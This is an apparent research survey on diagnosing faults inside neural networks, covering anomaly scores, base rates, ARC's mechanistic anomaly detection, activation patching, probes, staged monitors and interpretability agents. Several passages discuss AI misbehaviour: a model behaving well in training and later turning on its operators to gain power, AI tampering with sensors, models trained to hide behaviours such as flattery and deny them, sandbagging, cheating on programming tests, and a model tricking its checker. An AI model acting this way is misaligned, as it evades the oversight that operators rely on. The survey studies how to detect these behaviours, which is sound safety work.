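The left side increases with the likelihood ratio, so a classifier trained to distinguish unlabeled inputs from trusted ones learns to rank inputs by how likely they are to be faulty, without any labeled faults. This may partly explain why scoring whole batches helped in EleutherAI's experiments.

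The method has two weaknesses in this setting. If normal unlabeled inputs differ from trusted ones, perhaps because the questions are harder, the classifier will learn that difference too. And if faults are rare, they give the classifier only a small difference to learn. With one fault in 10,000 inputs, activations 90 times as likely with a fault as without one raise the left side only from about 1 to 1.009.

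### Comparing layers

The constant c is the same for every input at a given layer, so it doesn't affect their ranking there, but it differs between layers. On normal inputs, D² averages d, the number of activations. If the activations are Gaussian, an input with D² = 40 at a layer of 10 activations is very unusual, about 6.7 standard deviations above the average. An input with D² = 1,050 at a layer of 1,000 activations is only 1.1 standard deviations above the average, although its D² is far greater.

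Standardizing the scores fixes this, but it makes them comparable only as measures of how rare a reading is on normal inputs. Suppose two activations are Gaussian on normal inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each is now 3 units from its mean. A fault would spread the first evenly over a range of 10 units and the second over a range of 1,000. The likelihood ratio of fault to normal behavior is √(2π) e^4.5 divided by the width of the range, which is about 23 for the first activation and 0.23 for the second. The first reading is therefore evidence of a fault and the second is evidence against one, even though both are equally rare on normal inputs.

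### The base rate

The constant also contains the prior odds. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs, and the network goes wrong on one input in 10,000. In a million inputs there are 100 faults, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. So 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, indicate a real fault.

| Share of inputs with a fault | Share of flags that are correct |
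|---|---|
| One in 2 | 98.9% |
| One in 100 | 47.6% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Every row describes the same detector, with the same AUROC. A test set in which half the inputs are anomalous corresponds to the top row and can make a detector look far more trustworthy than it would be in use. When faults occur at a rate of one in 10,000, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000 for half its flags to be correct.

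Whether 0.9% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer who checked only flagged inputs would find one fault per 112 checks, compared with one per 10,000 when checking at random. But a company that blocked every flagged output would block 111 good outputs for each bad one.

Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* adds the prior that an anomaly score lacks. It describes a monitor that must identify known faults and detect unfamiliar ones in the large ground antennas that track spacecraft. The monitor uses Bayes' rule to combine a model of the data with prior estimates of how likely the data are to come from a known or an unknown source.

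### One fault, several high scores

Even with the right constant, an activation score would still check whether a value is within its usual range, whereas GDE checks whether a component's output is right for its inputs.

The example circuit shows how an anomaly score differs from a probability of fault. Suppose B and C are always 2 in the trusted runs, while A, D and E vary independently and are each equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. X, Y and Z each have a mean of 6 and a variance of 8/3, and F and G each have a mean of 12 and a variance of 16/3. The range score of a reading is its squared distance from the mean divided by the variance.

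For comparison, a second score uses each component's inputs to predict its output and divides the squared error by 0.25, as if the predictions were normally off by about 0.5. The table shows three new runs, with A, D and E equal to 3 unless otherwise noted, and omits scores of zero:

| What happens | X, Y, Z, F, G | Range scores | Scores given the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2's output is 6 too high | 6, 12, 6, 18, 18 | Y 13.5, F 6.75, G 6.75 | M2 144 |
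| A1's output is 2 too low | 6, 6, 6, 10, 12 | F 0.75 | A1 16 |
| Nothing is broken, but A = 9 | 18, 6, 6, 24, 12 | X 54, F 27 | – |

In the first run, the broken multiplier raises the range score at every point downstream, although both adders add correctly. In the second run, the range scores miss the broken adder because 10 is an ordinary value for F and is wrong only for these inputs. In the third run, an unusual input to a healthy circuit gives the highest range score in the table. Scores that take the inputs into account are correct in all three runs.

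One can easily compute such a score for a component's output given its inputs by subtracting the squared Mahalanobis distance of the inputs from that of the inputs and output together. The difference equals the squared error of the best linear prediction of the output from the inputs, divided by that error's variance. The prediction can also be nonlinear. *Novelty detection for the identification of abnormalities*, which grew out of work on vibration in jet engines, trains a neural network on normal data to predict one value from others, so that a large prediction error can indicate a fault.

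A broken adder doesn't follow its rule, but a layer of a neural network always computes exactly what its weights specify. If a detector used the real weights to predict a layer's output from all its inputs, the error would always be zero, even when the network's answer was badly wrong.

The prediction is informative only if it comes from a model simpler than the layer, such as a small one fitted to trusted inputs. A large error then means the layer is doing something the simpler model leaves out, which may be a backdoor or a harmless computation that the trusted inputs never required. In the third run above, the rule X = A × C still holds at A = 9, but a predictor trained only on values between 2 and 4 might fail there and raise a false alarm.

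### Competing explanations

When one fault raises several scores, adding them counts the same evidence more than once. In the first run above, the three range scores total 27. But X and Z are normal, so the high readings at F and G follow from the one at Y and add no evidence. If we ignore the constants, Y's score alone multiplies the odds by e^6.75, or about 850. The sum would multiply them by e^13.5, or about 730,000. A covariance matrix fitted to all the scores together can remove some of this double counting, but the resulting score still can't distinguish one fault from three.

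Separate scores also cannot show that one fault makes another unnecessary to explain a reading. In the example circuit, after measuring F = 10, A1, M1 and M2 each have a 34% posterior probability of being broken. If a technician then tests A1 and finds it broken, that fault fully explains the reading, and M1's probability drops back to its prior of 1%. If A1 works, M1's probability rises to 50%. A score computed only from M1's own readings would not change in either case.

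The error is large if someone treats the three probabilities as independent:

| After F = 10 | Correct probability | If the three were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None of A1, M1 and M2 is broken | 0 | 0.29 |
| Exactly one is broken | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Two or three are broken | 0.01 | 0.26 |

GDE avoids this because, unlike an anomaly detector, it assigns probabilities to candidates that are competing explanations of the whole circuit. Evidence for [A1] therefore lowers the probability of [M1], and vice versa.

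### The Alignment Research Center's proposal

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a kind of anomaly detection that does use explanations. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. On a carefully prepared training set, the predicted images show the diamond because it is really there. On a new input, they might show it because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the cameras. ARC wants to find the explanation that normally holds on the training set and flag any input where it doesn't account for the model's prediction.

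Checking whether the usual explanation holds for an input is closer to what a diagnostician wants than measuring distance from a mean, because a strange input can still count as normal if it passes that check.

The explanation may combine many reasons, and nobody knows which are bad. ARC therefore chooses a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of bad reasons on the training set. It calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if the set accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases. The detector flags a new input if any plausibly good set fails to explain it.

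In an invented example with ε = 0.01, the diamond appears on camera in the training set for one of three reasons: a locked door kept everyone out (60% of cases), a guard stopped a thief (39.5%), or a faulty camera repeated an old image (0.5%). A plausibly good set can leave out the faulty camera but neither of the other reasons. If the camera repeats an old image on a new input, the set containing only the door and the guard fails to explain the image, so the detector flags the input. If a guard stopped a thief, every plausibly good set explains the image, so the detector doesn't flag the input.

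Leaving out a reason in ARC's method resembles suspending a component's rule in GDE. Both methods remove named parts of an account and work out what follows from the rest, which is impossible with a single distance. But GDE searches for assumptions whose removal makes the rest consistent with the observations, whereas ARC's method searches for reasons whose removal leaves the output unexplained. ARC's method also uses the worst permitted case instead of weighting cases by probability, so it produces a flag rather than a posterior.

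The result also depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. Suppose it lists 79 ways for a guard to stop a thief, each accounting for 0.5% of cases. A plausibly good set can then leave out any one of them, so the detector would flag every case in which a guard stopped a thief. ARC acknowledges this kind of false alarm and considers it manageable, for example by making ε smaller, which requires a training set with even fewer bad cases.

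ARC considers false alarms in new situations more serious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the detector may flag a clever defense against the first thief as readily as tampering. One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, its presence explains both readings, however the thief was stopped, whereas readings from two tampered sensors agree for a different reason. ARC would therefore look for where the causes of the two readings first meet.

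David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that this remedy will work. His *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* discusses a version that removes some of the AI's actions, or some of the reasons they worked, and checks whether the sensors would then contradict each other. If the AI had tampered with the cameras, removing half of the tampering would leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. But if a thief is tampering with the cameras and an honest AI is defending them, removing half of the AI's defenses produces the same contradiction, so the check would wrongly flag the honest AI. Matolcsi reports that ARC has no solution to this problem. He also expects frequent false alarms from harmless novelties, such as a thief using an unfamiliar drill.

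He also objects that a detector of unusual reasons could miss a model that behaves well in training only to gain power later. When the model turns on its operators, it may be acting for the same reason as before. ARC hopes that the two kinds of behavior involve different mechanisms, even if they use the same parts of the model. Which of them is right may depend on how broadly one defines a "reason", and neither has a definition precise enough to settle the question.

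Matolcsi worries most that nobody knows what the algorithms would look like. The Alignment Research Center's own 2026 account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, agrees that no one has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". ARC is first trying to explain why models perform well at all. Christiano's *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%.

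A rougher version may be possible without a theory of explanation. Jenner suggests searching for any account that fits the trusted inputs but fails on the new one, and cites the backdoor defense ASSET as an example. But the search needs limits. ARC warns that if there is no restriction on which cases an account covers, some account will fail on any given input, and the detector will flag everything.

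### Where priors over parts could come from

Ranking candidates in a network as GDE does would also require a prior probability of fault for each part. De Kleer and Williams could rely on manufacturers' failure rates because a factory makes thousands of copies of the same adder and some break. A layer of a trained network has no such record. It also doesn't wear out, so "broken" would have to mean something like "contributing to a bad output on this input".

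The simplest option is to give every part the same small fault rate, so that candidates with the fewest parts rank first. But while a circuit comes divided into components, a researcher could divide a network into layers, neurons or sparse autoencoder features. The ranking would depend heavily on that choice, because a fault confined to one layer might involve 300 neurons. It is also doubtful that the parts fail independently, because a single training run produces all of them, much as a single bad batch can supply every adder in a circuit.

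Data could provide a fault rate for the network as a whole. In Scott and Blanchard's formula, the left side can never fall below 1 − r. If some kind of activation is only 0.7 times as common among unlabeled inputs as among trusted ones, at least 30% of the unlabeled inputs must be faulty, provided the normal ones match the trusted set. The formula gives no upper limit without a further assumption, because faults that look exactly like normal behavior can't be detected from the activations.

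Counting faults is slow when they are rare. If one input in 10,000 causes a fault, it takes about 30,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* also warns that a model smarter than the program checking its outputs could trick that program into passing a catastrophic output. ARC therefore wants to estimate the rate of catastrophes from the model's weights. A talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling, though the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. If the approach succeeded on large models, it could supply the prior probability of a fault for a whole network, but dividing that probability among the parts would still require knowing how each part contributes to failures.

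Until such estimates exist, a developer could measure a detector's detection and false-alarm rates in tests with planted faults, then report the probability of a fault for several assumed base rates. A flag from the detector in the base-rate example would have a likelihood ratio of 90, which users could multiply by their own prior odds. Jenner's warning that such tests may be poor proxies would still apply.

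## Choosing which internal quantities of a network to inspect

Each circuit reading takes time and effort, whereas one run of a neural network computes every activation, and a researcher can record them all. But the researcher can run only a limited number of experiments that change an activation and rerun the network, and has limited labeled examples, human attention, and computing time while the network is in use.

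### Activation patching and its shortcut

A recorded activation shows what a component computed, but not whether the output depended on it. Here a component is a part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, which moves information between tokens. Activation patching tests the dependence by experiment. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt and on a contrasting prompt, and save the activations from both runs.
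2. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the contrasting run.
3. Compare the output with that of the original clean run.

In the much-studied indirect object identification (IOI) task, the network should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The contrasting prompt uses different names. If patching one attention head from the contrasting run into the clean run greatly lowers the score of "Mary" relative to a wrong name, the answer depended on that head. Patching from the clean run into the contrasting run shows whether a component is enough to restore the right answer.

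Researchers who don't know where to look usually patch every component in turn, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls exploratory patching. This takes a separate run for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion patchable neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If a component's activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the contrasting one, and m measures the output, then

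estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The derivative ∂m/∂a measures how fast m changes with the activation a on the clean prompt. For any number of components, two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives all the derivatives.

The estimate is exact only if m is linear between a and a′. Suppose m = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, and patching changes a from 6 to −2. The true effect is 0.119 − 0.998 = −0.88. But the slope at a = 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which is 44 times too small.

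### Ranking first, verifying afterwards

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to estimate the size of each component's effect, then patch components in descending order of that estimate to measure the exact effects. An overestimate does little harm because the exact measurement corrects it, but an underestimate can rank an important component so low that nobody patches it.

To compare rankings, they count the forward passes needed to verify the K components with the largest true effects, including any used to make the estimates. If the three most important components rank 1st, 2nd and 500th, verifying the top two takes two patches, but verifying all three takes 500 instead of the three a perfect ranking would need. On Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in blocks and searching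 the most important blocks first.

Their improved version, AtP\*, corrects two causes of underestimates. One is the flat curve in the example above, which often occurs in attention, so AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses derivatives only for the rest of the network.

The other is cancellation, in which opposing effects mask each other, like the canceling faults in the multiplier circuit. Suppose a component raises m by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

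AtP\* repeats the estimate once for each layer, ignoring any effect that passes through that layer. In a ten-layer network, the estimate is 1.00 without the layer that carries the indirect effect, 0 without the component's own layer, and 0.01 without any one of the other eight. AtP\* adds the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers, so the new estimate is 1.08/9, or 0.12.

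Some important components may still rank too low. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the unverified components and calculate an upper limit on the effects they could have missed. They assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects.

### Tests since 2024

Mueller, Geiger and others tested whether the top-ranked parts of a network can do a task together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, keep the selected parts, patch everything else, and compute the share of the behavior that remains:

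f = (m_selected − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and m_none is its value when everything is patched. Computing f for selections ranging from 0.1% of the network to all of it gives a curve. The area between this curve and f = 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), and its best possible value is zero. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which also increases when a selection does the task better than the full network.

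The table gives the CMD for the three cases in which Mueller and colleagues could afford exact patching. Except in the fourth row, the methods score connections between components:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen 2.5, IOI | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
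| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over several inputs between the two prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Exact patching performed best on GPT-2, but on Qwen it performed far worse than its own approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also point out that measuring each connection separately, even exactly, may not predict the effect of changing many together. Ranking whole components worked poorly partly because MIB counts each component as including all its outgoing connections, which puts component rankings like AtP\*'s at a disadvantage.

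Later methods have improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods lowered the best CMD for Qwen on multiple choice from 0.05 to 0.04. Another entry discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. It matched or beat the earlier methods in several cases, but its CMD for Llama 3.1 on multiple choice was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

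*RelP* (2025) replaces the derivatives with coefficients that trace the output's dependence back through the layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tries this substitution in MIB's two best attribution methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature. With this correction, the ranking found 83% of the five most important heads in one GPT-2 task, up from 70%. On MIB, the corrected method beat both main versions of attribution patching in five of six settings.

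### Using exact patches to correct the estimates

Exact patches are sometimes better used on the estimates likely to have the largest errors than on the largest estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a large effect does not mean a large error. If one estimate is 5.0 and usually off by 0.1, and another is 0.5 and usually off by 2, patching the second component removes twenty times as much error as patching the first.

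Zhang and colleagues also use exact patches to correct the estimates for components they don't patch. Because many errors on any one prompt have the same sign, they patch a small sample of components, chosen to include large and small estimates, and add the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched component. If the sampled errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the median is 0.3, so an estimate of 1.1 becomes 1.4. They use the remaining patches to verify the largest estimates.

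With 256 exact patches per layer on Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with devoting the same running time entirely to the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error nearly doubled on two of three tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using earlier prompts to learn which components to verify. Over 10,000 prompts on Qwen3 8B, with 16 exact patches per prompt, this reduced the error by 12% on IOI but increased it by 20% on a factual recall task. All these comparisons take the extra measurements into account. But they measure how accurately a method estimates every component's effect, and measuring an uncertain effect, like measuring an uncertain wire in a circuit, may not help to decide between explanations.

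### Four suspects

A small example shows how GDE's rule would choose a patch. Suppose exactly one of four components is responsible for an output, with probability 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. Patching a group changes the output if the group includes the responsible component, and otherwise does nothing. Every hypothesis predicts the result of every patch, so the expected information is simply the entropy of the result:

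| Patch | Probability that the output changes | Expected information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| A and D together | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| A and B together | 0.7 | 0.61 |

The entropy rule favors patching A and D together, or equally B and C, over patching only A, the most likely component. The advantage is tiny and disappears over the whole search. A search that starts with a pair always takes two patches to find the responsible component, while patching A, then B, then C takes 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 patches on average.

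Patching components in groups helps much more when many of them are equally likely to be responsible. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. If exactly one were responsible and all were equally likely, patching half the remaining candidates each time would find it in ten patches, while patching heads individually would take about 512 on average.

But many behaviors involve more than one component. The best-known account of IOI in GPT-2 small, which *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) calls a landmark, involves 26 of the model's 144 heads. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144. If all were equally likely, finding the right set would take at least 95 yes-or-no patches on average, while patching every head individually takes 144. Choosing patches well could then save at most about a third of them, although the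 size of each effect might give more information than a yes or no.

### When components back each other up

The calculation for the four suspects fails if A and B back each other up, so that either can produce the output alone. Patching A and D together changes nothing, which appears to rule out both. Patching B then changes nothing, so the researcher wrongly concludes that C is responsible. Patching the components one at a time leads the researcher to conclude that D is responsible instead. Patching A and B together would reveal the backup, but the entropy rule scores this patch lower because it assumes that only one component is responsible.

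The rule works again if the researcher adds the missing hypothesis. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that A and B back each other up, and the other probabilities each shrink by a tenth to keep the total at 1. Patching A and C together is now one of the two best choices under the rule. If that changes nothing, and patching B alone also changes nothing, only two hypotheses remain: the backup, with probability 0.53, and D, with 0.47. Patching A and B together distinguishes between them. However, 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and larger groups can back each other up too.

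GPT-2 small has such backups. In the IOI task, some "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if a researcher disables them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) find in *Slaying the Hydra* that when the backups can compensate, the main heads have an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Holding possible backups at their original values while patching raises the main heads' effect to 1.16, above the backups' 0.60.

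JuntaLearner patches groups of heads. It starts with large groups and gradually shrinks them, sampling heads more often if their groups have had large effects. Like GDE, it uses earlier results to choose later tests, but it favors groups expected to have large effects rather than tests expected to be informative.

Across 15 combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much of the behavior disappears when they patch the top-ranked heads. JuntaLearner, with one setting per model, averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for exact patching of individual heads. The gain is very small, given how badly individual patching misjudges the name movers. Holding backups at their original values lowered the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. The method's clearer advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact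 patching.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in reducing a network modeled on a brain's wiring to the neurons it needs. The method removes a group of neurons and, if the network then fails, splits the group and tests the parts. If k of the n neurons are necessary, this should take about k log n tests. But removing two neurons together can destroy a function that the network keeps when either is removed alone, so the k log n limit no longer holds. The program therefore has to take removals that succeeded separately and test them together.

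### Choosing a layer for a linear probe

A linear probe only reads activations, so trying every layer takes little compute once there are labeled examples. *TRACE* (2026) gives a typical procedure. For each candidate layer, it trains a probe on four fifths of the examples to separate harmful responses from safe ones, then measures accuracy on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been held out once. It selects the layer with the highest average accuracy, taking the earlier layer if two tie.

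The best layer depends on both the behavior and the model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selected layer 20 of 32 (62.5% of the way through the model) for recognizing high-stakes situations, but a layer 37.5% of the way through the same model for deception. One possible reason is that the high-stakes examples were longer and more complicated. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had used the same high-stakes training data with a larger model and chosen layer 31 of 80 (about 39%). *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that the best depth differed across eight models and recommends choosing the layer separately for each. The best layer's score on the data used to choose it can be too high, because some of its lead over other layers may be luck.

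Choosing the most accurate probe is close to choosing the most informative reading. Suppose half the examples are harmful and a probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Its output provides 0.37 of the 0.69 nats needed to determine the label, and a more accurate probe would provide more. But this information value is an average over the training examples, whereas GDE chooses each new measurement for a particular device based on that device's earlier readings.

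The second-best layer may add little if it makes the same mistakes as the best. A better second choice would be the layer that adds the most information to what the best layer provides. *Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids choosing a single layer by training probes at six fixed depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

### Deciding which cases get a costlier check

When a model is in use, a linear probe can examine every case and send some to a slower, more accurate check, such as another language model. Here the choice is which cases to inspect, and it resembles GDE's problem more closely because the probe's reading determines whether a second test is worth running.

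*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares sending the cases with the highest scores, the lowest scores, or scores around the median. The reason to send cases around the median is that the probe should be most uncertain about them. But the paper does not recommend sending these cases in deployment, because if dangerous cases are rare, a case with a median score is almost certainly harmless.

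Even a case with a 50% probability of harm may not be the one most worth checking. Suppose letting a harmful case through costs 100, blocking a harmless one costs 1, and the second check is always right:

| Probability of harm | Best action without the check | Expected cost that the check would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Block | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | Block | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | Let through | 0.10 |

The check is most useful when the probability of harm is about 1%, because blocking a case and letting it through are then almost equally good choices. At 50%, blocking is clearly right, even though the result of the check is much harder to predict. To choose cases this way, the operator needs scores that correspond to real probabilities.

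Staged checks can save a lot of money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 system that kept most of a language-model classifier's performance while costing little more than its probe. *StepShield* (2026) gives figures for monitoring AI agents' steps, with text-matching rules instead of a probe as the first stage. The rules classify 74.2% of steps with high confidence, and a language model judges the other 25.8% at $0.0003 each. This costs about $77 per million steps, compared with $300 for sending them all to the language model. The share sent to the language model hardly changed when the proportion of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%. But steps that the rules misclassify with high confidence never reach the language model.

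### Agents that choose their own experiments

Some researchers now let an AI agent choose the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components involved in six known tasks and asked it to explain what each component does. In each round, the agent read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses, and chose further experiments, such as activation patching on prompts it had written. It averaged 14 tool calls per component.

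When the same model instead received the results of a fixed set of experiments and had to answer at once, it did about as well. Choosing experiments may still help, because the fixed set was already broad and the score depended only on the final explanation. Claude had also memorized the published IOI results from its training, including the numbers of individual heads. But it must have used some of the experimental evidence, since both versions did much worse on IOI when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results.

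Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set a harder task. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about the behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right:

| Tools available in addition to ordinary conversation | Success |
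|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Continuing raw text | about 35% |
| Continuing raw text, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |

The best tool did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to investigate, which had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

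Sheshadri and colleagues give several reasons why a useful tool may not help an agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. Agents followed misleading results. They also found it harder to think of the right hypothesis than to test one. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

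The agents in both experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so agents using newer models may choose better. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles, which describe activations in words, have not yet clearly helped interpretability agents.

### What the entropy rule would need

Almost no published work seems to choose patches, layers or activations inside a language model by expected information gain. The general method, Bayesian experimental design, is well established. As *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) explains, it needs a prior over the unknown quantity and a model of how likely each experimental result is. For network internals, some of the ingredients are available:

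| Ingredient | Circuit | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Possible tests | Points to measure | Patches, probes and prompts |
| Cost of a test | The technician's time | Computing time, labels and human attention |
| Rival hypotheses | Candidates, built from conflicts | Usually no list |
| Predicted results for each hypothesis | The circuit's rules | Usually missing |
| Prior probabilities | Failure rates | Usually missing |

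The closest example is probably *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which tries to restore abilities that a model is hiding. It uses active learning, a family of methods for choosing the next example or experiment, to select five layers to change. Changing these layers worked better than changing five random ones. But seven of the eight selection rules recovered at least 90% of the ability, and the strongest rules chose layers by the size of their effect, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer information gain.

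Other fields have gone further. Neuroscientists can stimulate several neurons at once to find which ones influence another. *Online neural connectivity estimation with ensemble stimulation* (2020) notes that researchers often choose such group tests one after another, based on the information each will provide. These researchers have a definite list of possible connections and a model of how each would affect the result. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) keeps several weighted rival models of a dataset and selects the experiment expected to reveal the most about which model is right and what its parameters are.

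*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) may offer a way to get the missing predictions. A network observes the effects of changes to its own components and fits a model that predicts the effects of changes not yet tried. A single model would not provide rival hypotheses, but several models that fit the same results and disagree about the next result could provide both the hypotheses and their predictions.

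Agents could already try a simple version of this, since they list hypotheses in every round. An earlier paper describes a head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts. Suppose an agent started with two equally likely hypotheses, one predicting that the previous token would receive the most attention in 95% of texts and the other predicting 42%. By the entropy formula, checking one text would provide 0.18 nats of information on average about which hypothesis is right. The agent could skip any prompt on which both hypotheses predict the same result, because checking it would provide no information.
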